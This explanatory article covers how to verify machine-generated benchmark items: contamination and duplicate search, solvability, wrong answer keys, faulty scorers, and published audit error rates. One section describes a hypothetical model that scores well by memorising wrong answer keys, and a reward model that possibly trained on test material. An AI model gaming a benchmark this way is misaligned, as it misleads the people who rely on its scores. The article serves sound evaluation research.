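# Verifying that machine-generated test items are novel, valid and correctly scored

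## What a test item consists of and how it can be faulty

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. The result is usually the share of questions the system got right, and people compare systems by that number. Until recently, people wrote most of the questions. But strong systems now answer many hand-written sets almost without error, and popular sets spread across the web and into training data. Test builders therefore keep needing new questions. Because experts are slow and expensive, many builders now use machines to generate them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, the programs behind chatbots, in conference papers up to 2024. In 31.2% of the benchmarks, a language model had generated at least some of the material.

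Machines can generate test questions with little effort, but a generated question may not be new, may be impossible to solve, or may have a wrong recorded answer or faulty grading. Bean and colleagues advise test builders to verify every item, especially in automatically generated sets, and to check for contamination, which is the presence of a test item or something equivalent in a model's training data.

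### The parts of an item

An item is one unit of a test and consists of a question or task, an answer key and a scorer. The answer key is the answer recorded as correct, and it is still called the key when it is wrong. The scorer is whatever turns a response into a mark. For "What is 7 × 8?", the key is 56, and the scorer might be one line of code that compares the response with the characters "56". For a programming task, the scorer is usually a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run the submitted code and check whether it behaves as the task requires. For an essay or a proof, the scorer may be a language model, called a judge, that assesses the response.

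Builders often mix these scoring methods. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) scored multiple-choice items by exact match and short answers by numeric or symbolic comparison where possible, and left the remaining responses, about 22%, to a judge. It formally defines an item as a question, a reference answer and descriptive data such as format and difficulty, and treats scoring separately. Counting the scorer as part of the item is useful because the same question and reference answer can be sound under one scorer and useless under another.

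### How machines produce items

The generator is the language model or program that produced the item. In the simplest arrangement, a language model writes freely. Zheng and colleagues gave several models a summary of an existing test's topics and vocabulary, set quotas for subject, format and difficulty, and collected 16,669 items. The same model wrote each question and its key together, so a misunderstanding in one could easily carry over into the other.

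A generator can also rewrite an existing problem, called a seed item, by changing its names, numbers or wording or by adding a step. The new item is then based on a problem people have already used, but that problem may itself be faulty. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced wrong answer keys in several benchmarks back to older datasets, sometimes through many generated variants of one faulty original.

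Template filling uses ordinary code for most of the generation. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a seed question in which Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob. A language model turns the seed into a sentence with slots for the names and the numbers *n* and *k*, a routine that draws values with 0 < *k* < *n* < 100, and a program that returns *n* − *k*. Before anyone uses the template, the program must reproduce the seed's known answer, 3. After that, each new question takes one program run. The language model can also change the problem itself, for instance by having Alice buy *m* more apples, so that the answer becomes *n* − *k* + *m*. The seed's answer can't be used to check this new formula, so it must be confirmed another way.

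Programming tasks mostly come from code repositories, which store a software project's files and the history of every change. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) takes past changes from that history, rebuilds the software environment and runs the project's tests before and after each change. Tests that fail before the change and pass after it can then serve as the scorer. After a filter removed tasks whose written descriptions were too vague, more than 32,000 tasks in 20 programming languages remained. *SWE-Nexus* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) records which functions a test file executes and builds the task around them, so it does not depend on past changes and can combine several pieces of behaviour into one larger task.

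### One item, four faults

Suppose a generator produces an item that looks fine. The question is "Nadia buys 20 pencils at $0.25 each and 4 notebooks at $0.50 each. How much does she pay in total, in dollars?" The key is 7, and the scorer compares the response with the character "7".

Nadia's item, however, is a copy of a question from GSM8K, a human-written set of school word problems. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the original, in which Peter buys 20 popsicles at $0.25 and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50. A model that has memorized Peter's total can return 7 without multiplying anything. Researchers call an item like Nadia's a semantic duplicate, meaning that it shares few words with another text but the same solution solves both. To check for duplicates, a builder can search for earlier versions of the item. If the training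 data are unavailable, the builder can instead test whether a model behaves as if it had seen the item.

If the generator omits the price of the notebooks, the answer key still gives 7, but nobody can derive that from the text. A less obvious error is ambiguous wording, as in "20 pencils and 4 notebooks at $0.50 each". The price may apply to everything, for a total of $12, or only to the notebooks, which leaves the pencils without a price. A solvability check tests the question alone for missing information, contradictions and ambiguous wording.

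If the original wording is restored but the generator counts only one notebook when it writes the key, the key becomes 5.50, and a model that correctly answers 7 is marked wrong. A short program that computes 20 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.50 exposes the error. For questions that no program can compute, builders compare the answers of several models and closely check any key that differs from them.

Even after the key is corrected to 7, the scorer can be faulty. If a model responds "$7.00", a scorer that compares characters marks the response wrong. Truong and colleagues found this fault in the question about Peter's popsicles, where the automatic grader accepted $7 and rejected $7.00. A looser scorer that searches for a 7 anywhere in the response makes the opposite error and gives full marks to "either 7 or 12". Testing the scorer on right answers in several notations and on wrong answers that resemble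 right ones can catch both errors. Tests that grade code should be checked in the same way.

An item is faulty if it is invalid, has a wrong key or has a scorer that marks answers wrongly. A copied item may have none of these defects, but a correct answer to it may not show ability. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) classifies faults a little differently, for tests in which an AI system carries out tasks with tools. Task validity means that a system can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that a positive result indicates success. The copied item lacks task validity because a system can pass without the ability, and the item with the missing price lacks it because a system can have the ability and still fail. The strict scorer violates outcome validity. The paper places the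 checking of keys under task validity, although a wrong key also makes the result misleading.

A newly generated item can still have any of these faults. Its date rules out little beyond a verbatim copy in the training data of an older model. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five routes by which answer information reaches a model. Training data may contain the item itself, the document from which someone wrote it, the later outcome that settled the question, or many problems of the same pattern. The model may also find the answer during the test, for example on the web. Keeping the items secret blocks only the route through the item itself. In *AutoCode* (2025), language models that had to invent programming problems also tended to combine existing problem frameworks, and their judgments of novelty differed considerably from those of human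 experts.

A new date doesn't show that an item is valid either. Experts audited the harder variants from Cheng and colleagues, whose programs had all run without error, and still found templates with two readings, answer programs that mishandled the boundary between whole numbers and fractions, and number ranges that removed the intended difficulty. High difficulty is not evidence of validity either. Among the generators that Zheng and colleagues compared, those with more discarded items also tended to produce items that separated strong from weak models less well, which suggests that some of the apparent difficulty came from broken questions. The correlation of −0.62 is based on only six generators, so this is weak evidence.

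### Valid items and construct validity

An item is valid if it gives enough information to solve it, has only one defensible answer, and matches the question its builder meant to ask. A test made up of valid items can still be poor if the items are too similar. If they were all about the price of stationery, a high score would show that a model can multiply and add prices, but that would not be enough to claim that it can reason mathematically.

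Construct validity, a term from psychology, concerns whether the whole test measures the intended ability. A construct is a quantity that, unlike height, cannot be measured directly, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the abilities of language models as constructs. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is exact match with the answer key. Even if no item is faulty, the task may poorly represent the phenomenon, or the metric may poorly measure success at the task. For instance, competition problems for students without calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on them is weak evidence of success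 with larger numbers.

Evidence for construct validity comes from comparing scores across tests. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) more strongly than with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Checking individual items cannot provide this evidence, but without those checks the evidence is hard to interpret, because a low correlation might be due only to wrong answer keys.

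### Precision and recall of a check

Every check misses some faults and raises some false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty; recall is the share of faulty items that the check flags. Take a test of 1,000 items, 60 of them faulty, and a check that flags 80:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 908 | 920 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

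Precision is 48/80, or 60%, and recall is 48/60, or 80%. A builder who deletes everything the check flags loses 32 sound items and keeps 12 faulty ones among the remaining 920, or about 1.3%.

Precision depends heavily on how many items are faulty, so a figure measured on a test with many faulty items does not carry over to a cleaner one. On a test with 10 faulty items in 1,000, the same check would flag 8 of the 10 and, at the same rate of false alarms, about 34 sound items. Its precision would drop to 19%.

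Recall is harder to establish than precision. Truong and colleagues have a reviewer inspect the *k* most suspicious items. If TP(*k*) of them are faulty and the whole test contains *R* faulty items, precision is TP(*k*)/*k* and recall, which they call sensitivity, is TP(*k*)/*R*. The reviewer knows *k* and TP(*k*) after the inspection, but to know *R*, somebody must also have examined the items that the check did not flag. For GSM8K, they took *R* from an earlier manual revision, which had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. Their own expert then found 16 that the revision had missed. Recall measured against such a list covers only the faults somebody had already noticed. The methods they compared flagged different questions, and none found every known fault, which is a good reason to run several checks.

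### Why a few wrong keys matter

Suppose 60 of a test's 1,000 answer keys are wrong but the test is otherwise sound. A solver that answers every question correctly will score 94%. In general, if a share *e* of the keys is wrong, a model with true accuracy *a* scores *a*(1 − *e*), assuming its mistakes are spread evenly across the test and never match a wrong key. An error rate of 6% is realistic even for tests made by people. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found about that share in the validation set of ImageNet, a human-labelled collection of photographs. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) cites an estimate of 6.49% for MMLU, a human-written multiple-choice exam.

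| Model | True accuracy | Marks on 940 right keys | Marks on 60 wrong keys | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect solver | 100% | 940 | 0 | 94.0% |
| Model A | 96% | 902 | 0 | 90.2% |
| Model B | 98% | 921 | 0 | 92.1% |
| Model C, has memorised the wrong keys | 87.4% | 874 | 60 | 93.4% |

Models A and B keep their order, and the gap between them hardly shrinks, but their failures become harder to interpret. Model B made 20 mistakes but is marked wrong on 79 items, about three quarters of which have a wrong key. An engineer who studied those items to improve the model would mostly find faults in the test. This also happens in practice. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) attributes most of the remaining model errors on a majority of the older, mostly human-written benchmarks it examines to wrong labels or bad questions.

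The ceiling that wrong labels set on accuracy does not always limit a model's score. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a telephone speaker has finished, reports label accuracy of 97.1%, estimated from 197 clips and one listener. Its best model reached 86.13%, so the ceiling was not what limited it. Wrong labels can still distort scores that are far below the ceiling. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), the best model's accuracy on a sample from ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult photographs, rose from 42.5% to 53.0% once the scorer also accepted the labels that two judges proposed. Accepting more answers cannot lower a score, but a rise of 10.5 points is large.

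Model C is worrying because it outscores a model whose true accuracy is more than ten points higher. It gets 93% of the sound items right and gives the wrong answer recorded in the key on the other 60. If it had memorised every key, it would score 100%, which no model could reach by solving the items itself. Land and Bikel found a possible real instance among reward models, which rate the responses of other models. One reward model agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, while its peers did so 38% of the time. They could not tell from the responses alone whether it had trained on the test material or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

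It is less clear how often wrong keys change the ranking of models. Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, and found the relative rankings unchanged, although larger models reproduced the labelling errors more faithfully than smaller ones. But Truong and colleagues report that on GSM8K, the model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the revision and second from the top after it. When models have nearly solved a test, their scores differ so little that a few dozen items can decide the order.

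Correcting the answer keys also directly tests whether a model has memorised the old ones, because a model that had would be expected to lose marks on the items whose key changed. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) applied this to a human-labelled test of which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. GPT-5.5 gained 190 marks and lost 5 on the 211 changed items, so it is unlikely to have been repeating the published labels.

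## Error rates found when test sets were audited

In published audits, the share of faulty items ranges from about 1% to more than 40%. A builder can reasonably expect faults in a few percent of generated multiple-choice items that have passed a filter, and in about 10% of unfiltered ones. The share can be much higher for long tasks with many parts. Tests written by people do not reliably have fewer faults. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, has errors in about 6% of its questions, and two of the hardest expert-written tests have errors in a quarter or more of theirs. How much a builder can rely on any of these figures depends on what the auditors counted as a fault and how they chose the items.

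### Generated test sets

Zheng and colleagues ran automatic filters over all 16,669 generated items in BenchBench. Simple code rejected items that broke the required format. A panel of models then answered the questions. For some items, a judge checked the question, the answer key and a few of the panel's answers to decide whether the item was badly posed, ambiguous or wrongly keyed. The filters removed 1,776 items, or 10.7%.

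The filters removed 3.5% of the items from GPT-5 mini and 14.1% of those from Qwen3-Next. The gap between item types was wider, at 6% for multiple-choice items with one right answer and 24% for items that asked for a structured response, such as a table. The filters removed 4% of the items that the generators had labelled easiest and 20% of those labelled hardest. In computer science, they removed 6.4% of Llama 4 Maverick's English items and 23.9% of its Chinese ones. A builder therefore can't assume that a generator's error rate for one kind of item will hold for another.

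Two people also rated a sample of 150 items, 25 from each of six generators, covering several subjects and levels of quality. Both raters completed their labels for 146 items, and at least one of them marked a fatal flaw in five, or 3.4%. The rate among all the items that survived the filters may be different, because the sample may not have matched their mix of quality levels. The sample is also too small to compare generators. One generator had lost 12.6% of its items to the filters, yet the raters found no fatal flaw in the 22 they checked.

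Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, put far more effort into each item. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read a textbook chapter, wrote out a chain of solution steps, and then wrote a multiple-choice question that those steps would solve. Another, Claude Opus 4.6, checked the steps, the answer key and the wrong options. If a candidate failed the final check, the first model repaired it and the checks restarted, up to three times. The pipeline discarded only 8 of 2,080 candidates (0.4%). That is far below BenchBench's 10.7%, perhaps mainly because Islam and colleagues repaired failed items, whereas Zheng and colleagues deleted them.

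A machine-learning PhD graduate and a doctoral student in finance checked a random tenth of each problem set by solving the problems themselves, comparing their answers with the keys and reading the recorded solutions. They found 3 wrong keys among 100 machine-learning problems, none among 80 on corporate finance and none among 22 on personal finance. The personal finance result is weak evidence of a low error rate, since a set with one faulty problem in ten would still produce no errors in a sample of 22 about 10% of the time. All three machine-learning errors involved a constant or scaling factor that the generator left out or misapplied when it used a theorem, which leaves the question looking reasonable.

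The experts spent 118 hours checking problems, about 24 minutes each. At that pace, checking all 1,854 generated problems would take around 740 hours. Generating them cost about $515 in model fees.

Islam and colleagues also had the experts inspect 88 problems on which the answer of at least one of two strong models differed from the key. The experts found 2 wrong keys among these, against 3 in 202 random problems. The rate was only slightly higher, although wrong keys should be more common among such problems, as with Model B's failures in the earlier example. The numbers are too small to be conclusive, but a plausible explanation is that the same two models had written and checked the problems. If both missed a mistake during construction, they could easily miss it again, and their answers would then match the wrong key.

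*MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of the checklists used for scoring. The benchmark asks image generators to combine elements from several reference pictures. For each case, a language model writes a checklist of yes/no questions, and a judge answers them about the finished image. Five PhD-level auditors examined 2,962 checklist questions from 100 cases and found 37 of them (1.25%) incorrect, ambiguous or unanswerable. Each case has about 30 questions, so if the faulty ones were spread at random, roughly 31 of the 100 cases would contain at least one. The rate per case better indicates how many cases need repair, but the rate per question better indicates the effect on scores, because a single faulty question changes a case's score only slightly.

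*DeepSynth-Eval* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on writing long surveys of the scientific literature, had the strictest selection. Its tasks have about 200 checklist points each on average. Language models produced 322 candidate tasks. Six computer scientists kept 129 after a first round of screening and editing, and 96 after a second. Some of the rejected tasks had instructions so detailed that they gave away the checklist. In others, the generator had copied ticks and crosses from a table without the context needed to interpret them.

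The experts thus discarded 70% of the candidates. This rejection rate may include tasks that were merely mediocre, and it doesn't show how many faults remain in the final 96. In the second round, the same experts rejected 33 tasks, a quarter of those that had survived the first, so a single round of screening would have left these tasks in the set.

### Human-written test sets

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful audit of an ordinary human-written test. Fourteen experts checked 100 randomly chosen questions in each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 5,700 in all. They checked, in order, whether the wording and options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether that option matched the answer key. Where possible, they also traced the question to its source. More than 9% of the sampled questions were faulty.

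The 6.49% estimate for all of MMLU, quoted earlier, is lower because it weights each subject by its size. Suppose a test has one subject with 100 questions, half of them faulty, and another with 900 questions, 2% of them faulty. Equal samples from each would show an average error rate of 26%, but weighting the subjects by size gives the true rate for the test, 6.8%. Someone using only the smaller subject would need that subject's own rate, 50%. The experts found faults in 57 of 100 MMLU virology questions, and about a third of the 100 had a wrong key.

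Many of these faults arose when the test's builders copied questions from textbooks and websites. In college chemistry, part of a long question sometimes became option A, and option D disappeared. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. These copying errors differ from the misapplied constants in the generated machine-learning problems, so a check that works on a human-written test may miss the typical faults of a generated one.

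The experts also disagreed more in some subjects than in others. Gema and colleagues measured agreement among three of them with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa for whether a question was faulty at all was 1.0 in formal logic but 0.64 in human sexuality, so the error rate found in subjects like human sexuality depends partly on who does the audit.

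The error rate of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from experts in many fields, is publicly disputed. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and its listed answer was "oganesson". FutureHouse objected that people have made only five atoms of oganesson, that it is probably a solid, and that published lists of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. Scale AI, one of the exam's creators, then organised its own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and reported expert disagreement on about 18%. It added that the figure would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question. The rule for combining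 experts' opinions may therefore explain much of the gap between the two results.

The exam's construction probably contributed to its errors. Question writers had to show that leading models failed their question, and reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. A question with a wrong key easily passes the model check, because a model that answers it correctly appears to fail. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and models correctly answer 90% of the 950 sound ones. Only 95 sound questions remain, along with all 50 wrong ones if no model matches a wrong key, so the error rate rises from 5% to 34%. A builder who keeps only the generated items that models fail will have the same problem.

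Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts separately judged each question, its answer and its explanation, several models attempted the question repeatedly, and in-house experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections to the faulty questions that seemed repairable, and 1,143 questions were kept after revision. The researchers could not establish whether the other 689 were valid.

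The 73% includes questions that may not be faulty. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which does not affect scores, and an uncertain question may still be sound. In physics, engineering and the humanities, most of the questions that did not pass immediately were uncertain, and few had a demonstrated error in the wording.

The change in model scores gives a better idea of how many corrections affect the results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.04 points on the text-only questions whose wording or key had changed, and by 9.95 points on the full text-only set. If the unchanged questions contributed nothing to the gain, the changed ones must make up 9.95/38.04, or about 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for two more. Some of these corrections only repaired notation, but gains of 30 to 40 points suggest that a large share fixed serious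 faults.

FrontierMath, a set of original problems by professional mathematicians, has an even higher error rate. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem and that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After a human review, Epoch AI released a corrected version in June. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that 42% of the problems had errors, or 147 of the original 350. Epoch AI corrected 135 of these and removed 12. Tier 4, the most difficult group, had a similar error rate to the rest (19 of 50 problems against 128 of 300). But Epoch AI removed 7 of those 19 and only 5 of the 128, so faults in the hardest problems may be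 more difficult to repair.

### The rates and their denominators

| Test set and auditor | Rate | Denominator | Choice of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generated** | | | |
| BenchBench, filters (Zheng and colleagues) | 10.7% removed; 3.5–14.1% by generator | 16,669 items | All items, before release |
| BenchBench, two raters (Zheng and colleagues) | 3.4% with a fatal flaw | 146 items | Equal numbers per generator, across quality levels |
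| Textbook problems, pipeline (Islam and colleagues) | 0.4% discarded after attempts at repair | 2,080 candidates | All candidates, before release |
| Machine learning (Islam and colleagues) | 3% wrong keys | 100 problems | Random |
| Machine learning (Islam and colleagues) | 6.7% wrong keys | 15 problems | Random, from those a strong model "failed" |
| Corporate finance (Islam and colleagues) | 0% wrong keys | 80 problems | Random |
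| Corporate finance (Islam and colleagues) | 0% wrong keys | 47 problems | Random, from those a strong model "failed" |
| Personal finance (Islam and colleagues) | 0% wrong keys | 22 problems | Random |
| Personal finance (Islam and colleagues) | 3.8% wrong keys | 26 problems | Random, from those a strong model "failed" |
| MDMR-Bench (Zheng and colleagues) | 1.25% invalid | 2,962 checklist questions | From 100 cases covering all task types |
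| DeepSynth-Eval (Zhang and colleagues) | 70% rejected | 322 candidate tasks | All candidates, before release |
| **Human-written** | | | |
| MMLU (Gema and colleagues) | Over 9% faulty | 5,700 questions | 100 random questions per subject |
| MMLU (Gema and colleagues) | 6.49% faulty | Whole test | Estimate from the same sample, weighted by subject |
| MMLU virology (Gema and colleagues) | 57% faulty | 100 questions | Random |
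| Humanity's Last Exam (FutureHouse) | 29% contradicted by published research | Text-only chemistry and biology questions | Subject subset |
| Humanity's Last Exam (Scale AI) | 18% with expert disagreement; 25% if one dissenter is enough | Biology, chemistry and health questions | Subject subset |
| Humanity's Last Exam (Zhai and colleagues) | 46% revised, 28% uncertain | 2,500 questions | All questions |
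| Humanity's Last Exam (calculated from score gains) | About 26% with a changed question or key | Text-only questions | All text-only questions |
| FrontierMath, 2024 (Besiroglu and colleagues) | About 5% with errors | Subsample of problems | Random |
| FrontierMath, May 2026 (Epoch AI) | About a third with flagged fatal errors | Whole test | All problems, before human review |
| FrontierMath, June 2026 (Epoch AI) | 42% with errors | 350 problems | All problems |

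### Why the rates cannot be ranked

Islam and colleagues report lower error rates than the published 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU, and take this as a sign that their method produces reliable answer keys. It may, but the comparison is shaky because the MMLU figure counts unclear questions and garbled options as well as wrong keys. In virology, counting only wrong keys would lower the rate from 57% of questions to about a third. The two finance and machine-learning experts did look for unclear wording and found none, which strengthens the comparison, but they examined 202 random problems in all, against 5,700 for MMLU.

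The error rate an audit finds can depend more on when the audit takes place than on the quality of the generator. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 items, 100 of them faulty, and a filter removes 80 faulty items and 60 sound ones. An audit before filtering would find an error rate of 10%. An audit of the 860 remaining items would find 20 faulty ones, or 2.3%. The filter's removal rate is 14%, which includes sound items as well as faulty ones. If this rate were compared with the final error rate of another set, a stricter filter would make this set look worse.

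The error rate among flagged items measures the precision of the flag, not the error rate of the whole set. One of the 15 flagged machine-learning problems had a wrong key (6.7%), but the estimate for the whole set is the 3% found in the random sample. The chemistry and biology results for Humanity's Last Exam also can't be applied to the whole exam, since other subjects may have more or fewer errors.

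The error rate an audit finds can also depend on who does the checking. The teams that built the four generated sets organised the audits of them. Builders know what they meant a question to ask, so they may miss an ambiguity that would confuse a stranger, and they have an interest in a low figure. Their results are still useful, and builders do sometimes publish high figures, as Epoch AI did with the 42% for its own test. Outsiders can have an interest in the result too. The team behind HLE-Verified includes developers of the Qwen models, which compete on the exam.

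Finally, errors in very hard items can stay hidden for years. When FrontierMath appeared in 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of it. Suppose that 42% of its keys were already wrong. By the formula given earlier, a model with a true accuracy of 2% would have scored about 1.2%, too small a difference to notice. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would score only 52%, and reviewers could check the many items it confidently "failed". People have trouble finding these errors unaided, because a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve and the hardest take days. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the corrected version shows a significant increase in AI's mathematical abilities. A low error rate found when models failed nearly every item is therefore weak evidence that a test is sound, and its builders should audit it again once models begin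 to solve it.

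## Searching for earlier versions of an item

A builder can first search existing texts for a new item. A match is strong evidence that the item isn't novel, because the builder can read the earlier text and judge how much it reveals. Finding no match is weaker evidence that the item is novel, and how weak depends on what the builder counts as the same item, where they look and how the search compares texts.

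### Three levels of sameness

A verbatim copy repeats an item word for word, apart from formatting. A paraphrase asks the same question about the same things in different words or in another language. Two items can also have different stories but the same solution, as with Nadia's item and the GSM8K question about Peter's popsicles.

Some cases fall between these levels. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found an age puzzle in GSM8K's test set that differs from one in its training set in little more than names and numbers. They leave open whether such a pair counts as contamination.

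The level of similarity affects how much an earlier item helps a model. A model that has seen a copy or a close paraphrase can recall the answer. If it has seen only an item with the same solution but a different story, it still has to notice the resemblance and do the calculation, which may be the ability the builder wants to measure.

### Where to search

If the item was rewritten from a seed item, the seed is the obvious place to start. The two will often share a solution, so the builder mainly needs to decide whether the rewriting went far enough. Generators that are not asked to rewrite a particular item can also reproduce known problems. Yang and colleagues examined CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises that an OpenAI model had written as training data. They found rephrased versions of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a human-written programming test, apparently included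 unintentionally.

The builder should also compare the generated items with each other, with public benchmarks and with the web. Manem, Brahma and colleagues (2025), in *SAND-Math*, did all three for olympiad-style mathematics problems that a model had written from scratch, for training rather than testing. Comparing the problems with each other removed 1,293 near-copies, or 7.3%. Comparing the rest with the benchmarks they planned to use removed only 4 more. They then kept the 9,211 problems that a strong model failed, entered each into a search engine and discarded the 4%, or about 370, that closely resembled one of the top ten results.

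Manem and colleagues regard the 4 matches as a sign of novelty. But their benchmarks were small, and the web search suggests that many more problems closely resembled existing ones. No judge confirmed the web matches, so some may have been different problems on the same topic.

A search engine covers pages that are online now, but a model learned from pages its developers collected earlier. Some developers publish their training data, and many use the snapshots of the web that Common Crawl regularly publishes. These collections are too large to scan in full for each item, so searching them requires an index.

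### Matching words and characters

The simplest method is to list every run of *n* consecutive words in the item and look each one up in the corpus. The n-gram overlap is the proportion of these runs that appear in the corpus. OpenAI treated a shared run of 13 words as contamination for GPT-3, and a shared string of 50 characters as contamination for GPT-4.

Matching on shorter runs of words catches more copies but causes more false alarms. Yang and colleagues give the example of two unrelated algebra questions that both offer the four combinations of "true" and "false" as options. The options and their letters form a run of 12 words, enough to trigger a 10-word rule.

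*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a recent version of this method. The developers indexed the benchmark items and scanned their training data for any shared run of 8 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The program extended each match as far as possible, gave rare runs more weight and required closer matches for short items. In the worst-affected part of the data, 0.026% of documents matched. This figure doesn't measure how many benchmark items had a copy, because 260 matching documents in a million could all involve one item or 260 different ones. The developers acknowledge that the scan will not find paraphrases or translations.

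Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, built an index of 46 terabytes of text, most of it from the web. The index compresses the text to 44% of its original size and can count the occurrences of a string within seconds. To check an item, they cut it into overlapping strings of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and calculate

*η* = (strings that occur at least once in the corpus) / (all strings).

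They call an item clean if *η* is below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or more.

Nadia's item is "Nadia buys 20 pencils at $0.25 each and 4 notebooks at $0.50 each. How much does she pay in total, in dollars?" It has 22 words, which gives 10 runs of 13 words, 15 runs of 8 words and 12 strings of 50 characters. The table shows how many of these a search would find if the corpus contained only one earlier version. The paraphrase in the last row is "A pencil costs 25 cents and a notebook costs 50 cents. What is Nadia's bill for twenty pencils and four notebooks?"

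| Earlier version | 13-word runs found | 8-word runs found | 50-character strings found | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 10 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 12 of 12 (dirty) | 1.00 |
| "Maria" instead of "Nadia" | 9 of 10 | 14 of 15 | 11 of 12 (dirty) | 0.90 |
| Notebooks at $0.60 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 15 | 2 of 12 (clean) | 0.74 |
| Paraphrase | 0 of 10 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 12 (clean) | 0.00 |

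Changing one digit hides the copy from the 13-word search and makes the item "clean" by the 50-character rule. This is more likely with short items, because a change near the middle interrupts almost every long run of matching text. The paraphrase shares no two consecutive words with the item.

The last column gives the Jaccard similarity of two texts' three-word runs, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both texts. The item and the version with the $0.60 notebooks have 20 runs each and share 17, so their similarity is 17/23, or 0.74.

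MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity without comparing the full lists. A hash function turns every run into an apparently random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. The probability that the two texts' smallest numbers match equals their Jaccard similarity. With 100 different hash functions, about 74 would produce a match for the $0.60 version. MinHash works well for comparing thousands of generated items with each other, but poorly for finding an item inside a long web page, because the page's other text makes the similarity tiny even when the copy is perfect.

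Exact search rarely produces false alarms when the strings are long. When Xu and colleagues had a judge sort the dirty items, only 1–3% were false alarms. These were very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also appeared in an unrelated dialogue. For 58–83% of the dirty items, depending on the corpus, the question appeared with its correct answer in the same format as in the benchmark.

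The search also found many copies of human-written tests. In one large filtered collection of web pages, 27.7% of the sampled MMLU questions were dirty, as were 40.1% of the passages in SQuAD, a reading test. Humanity's Last Exam had no dirty questions. The search probably missed many copies, since even a difference in capital letters prevents a match.

### Allowing for changed words

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches a corpus for phrases similar to a given one, allowing some words to differ but keeping their order. The program represents each word as a list of numbers, so that related words have similar lists. It starts with words similar to the first word of the phrase and keeps those that occur in the corpus. It then extends each with words similar to the next one and drops any combination that does not occur. This pruning keeps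 the search fast, and 95% of test searches through 1.4 trillion tokens took less than 0.3 seconds.

For two phrases of equal length, the similarity is

1 − log(1 + Σ(*β*^(1 − *c*) − 1)),

where *c* is the similarity of each pair of corresponding words, *β* is 10,000 and the logarithm has base *β*. The result is close to the similarity of the worst-matching pair, with a small reduction for other mismatches. Between "gold medal" and "bronze medals", the word similarities are 0.63 and 0.85, and the formula gives 0.62. Inserted or missing words lower the score further, but a word like "the" costs little.

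Yoneda and colleagues cut each item into runs of 10 tokens and flagged the item if at least 80% of its runs had a match in the corpus with a similarity of 0.6 or more. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 items from seven human-written benchmarks, and this soft matching flagged 36 more. The researchers read all 36 and confirmed 29, of which 18 had small changes such as an added comma and 11 had different numbers. One of the 11 asked for the larger of two numbers, given their sum and difference. The corpus contained the same question with other numbers, followed by its solution.

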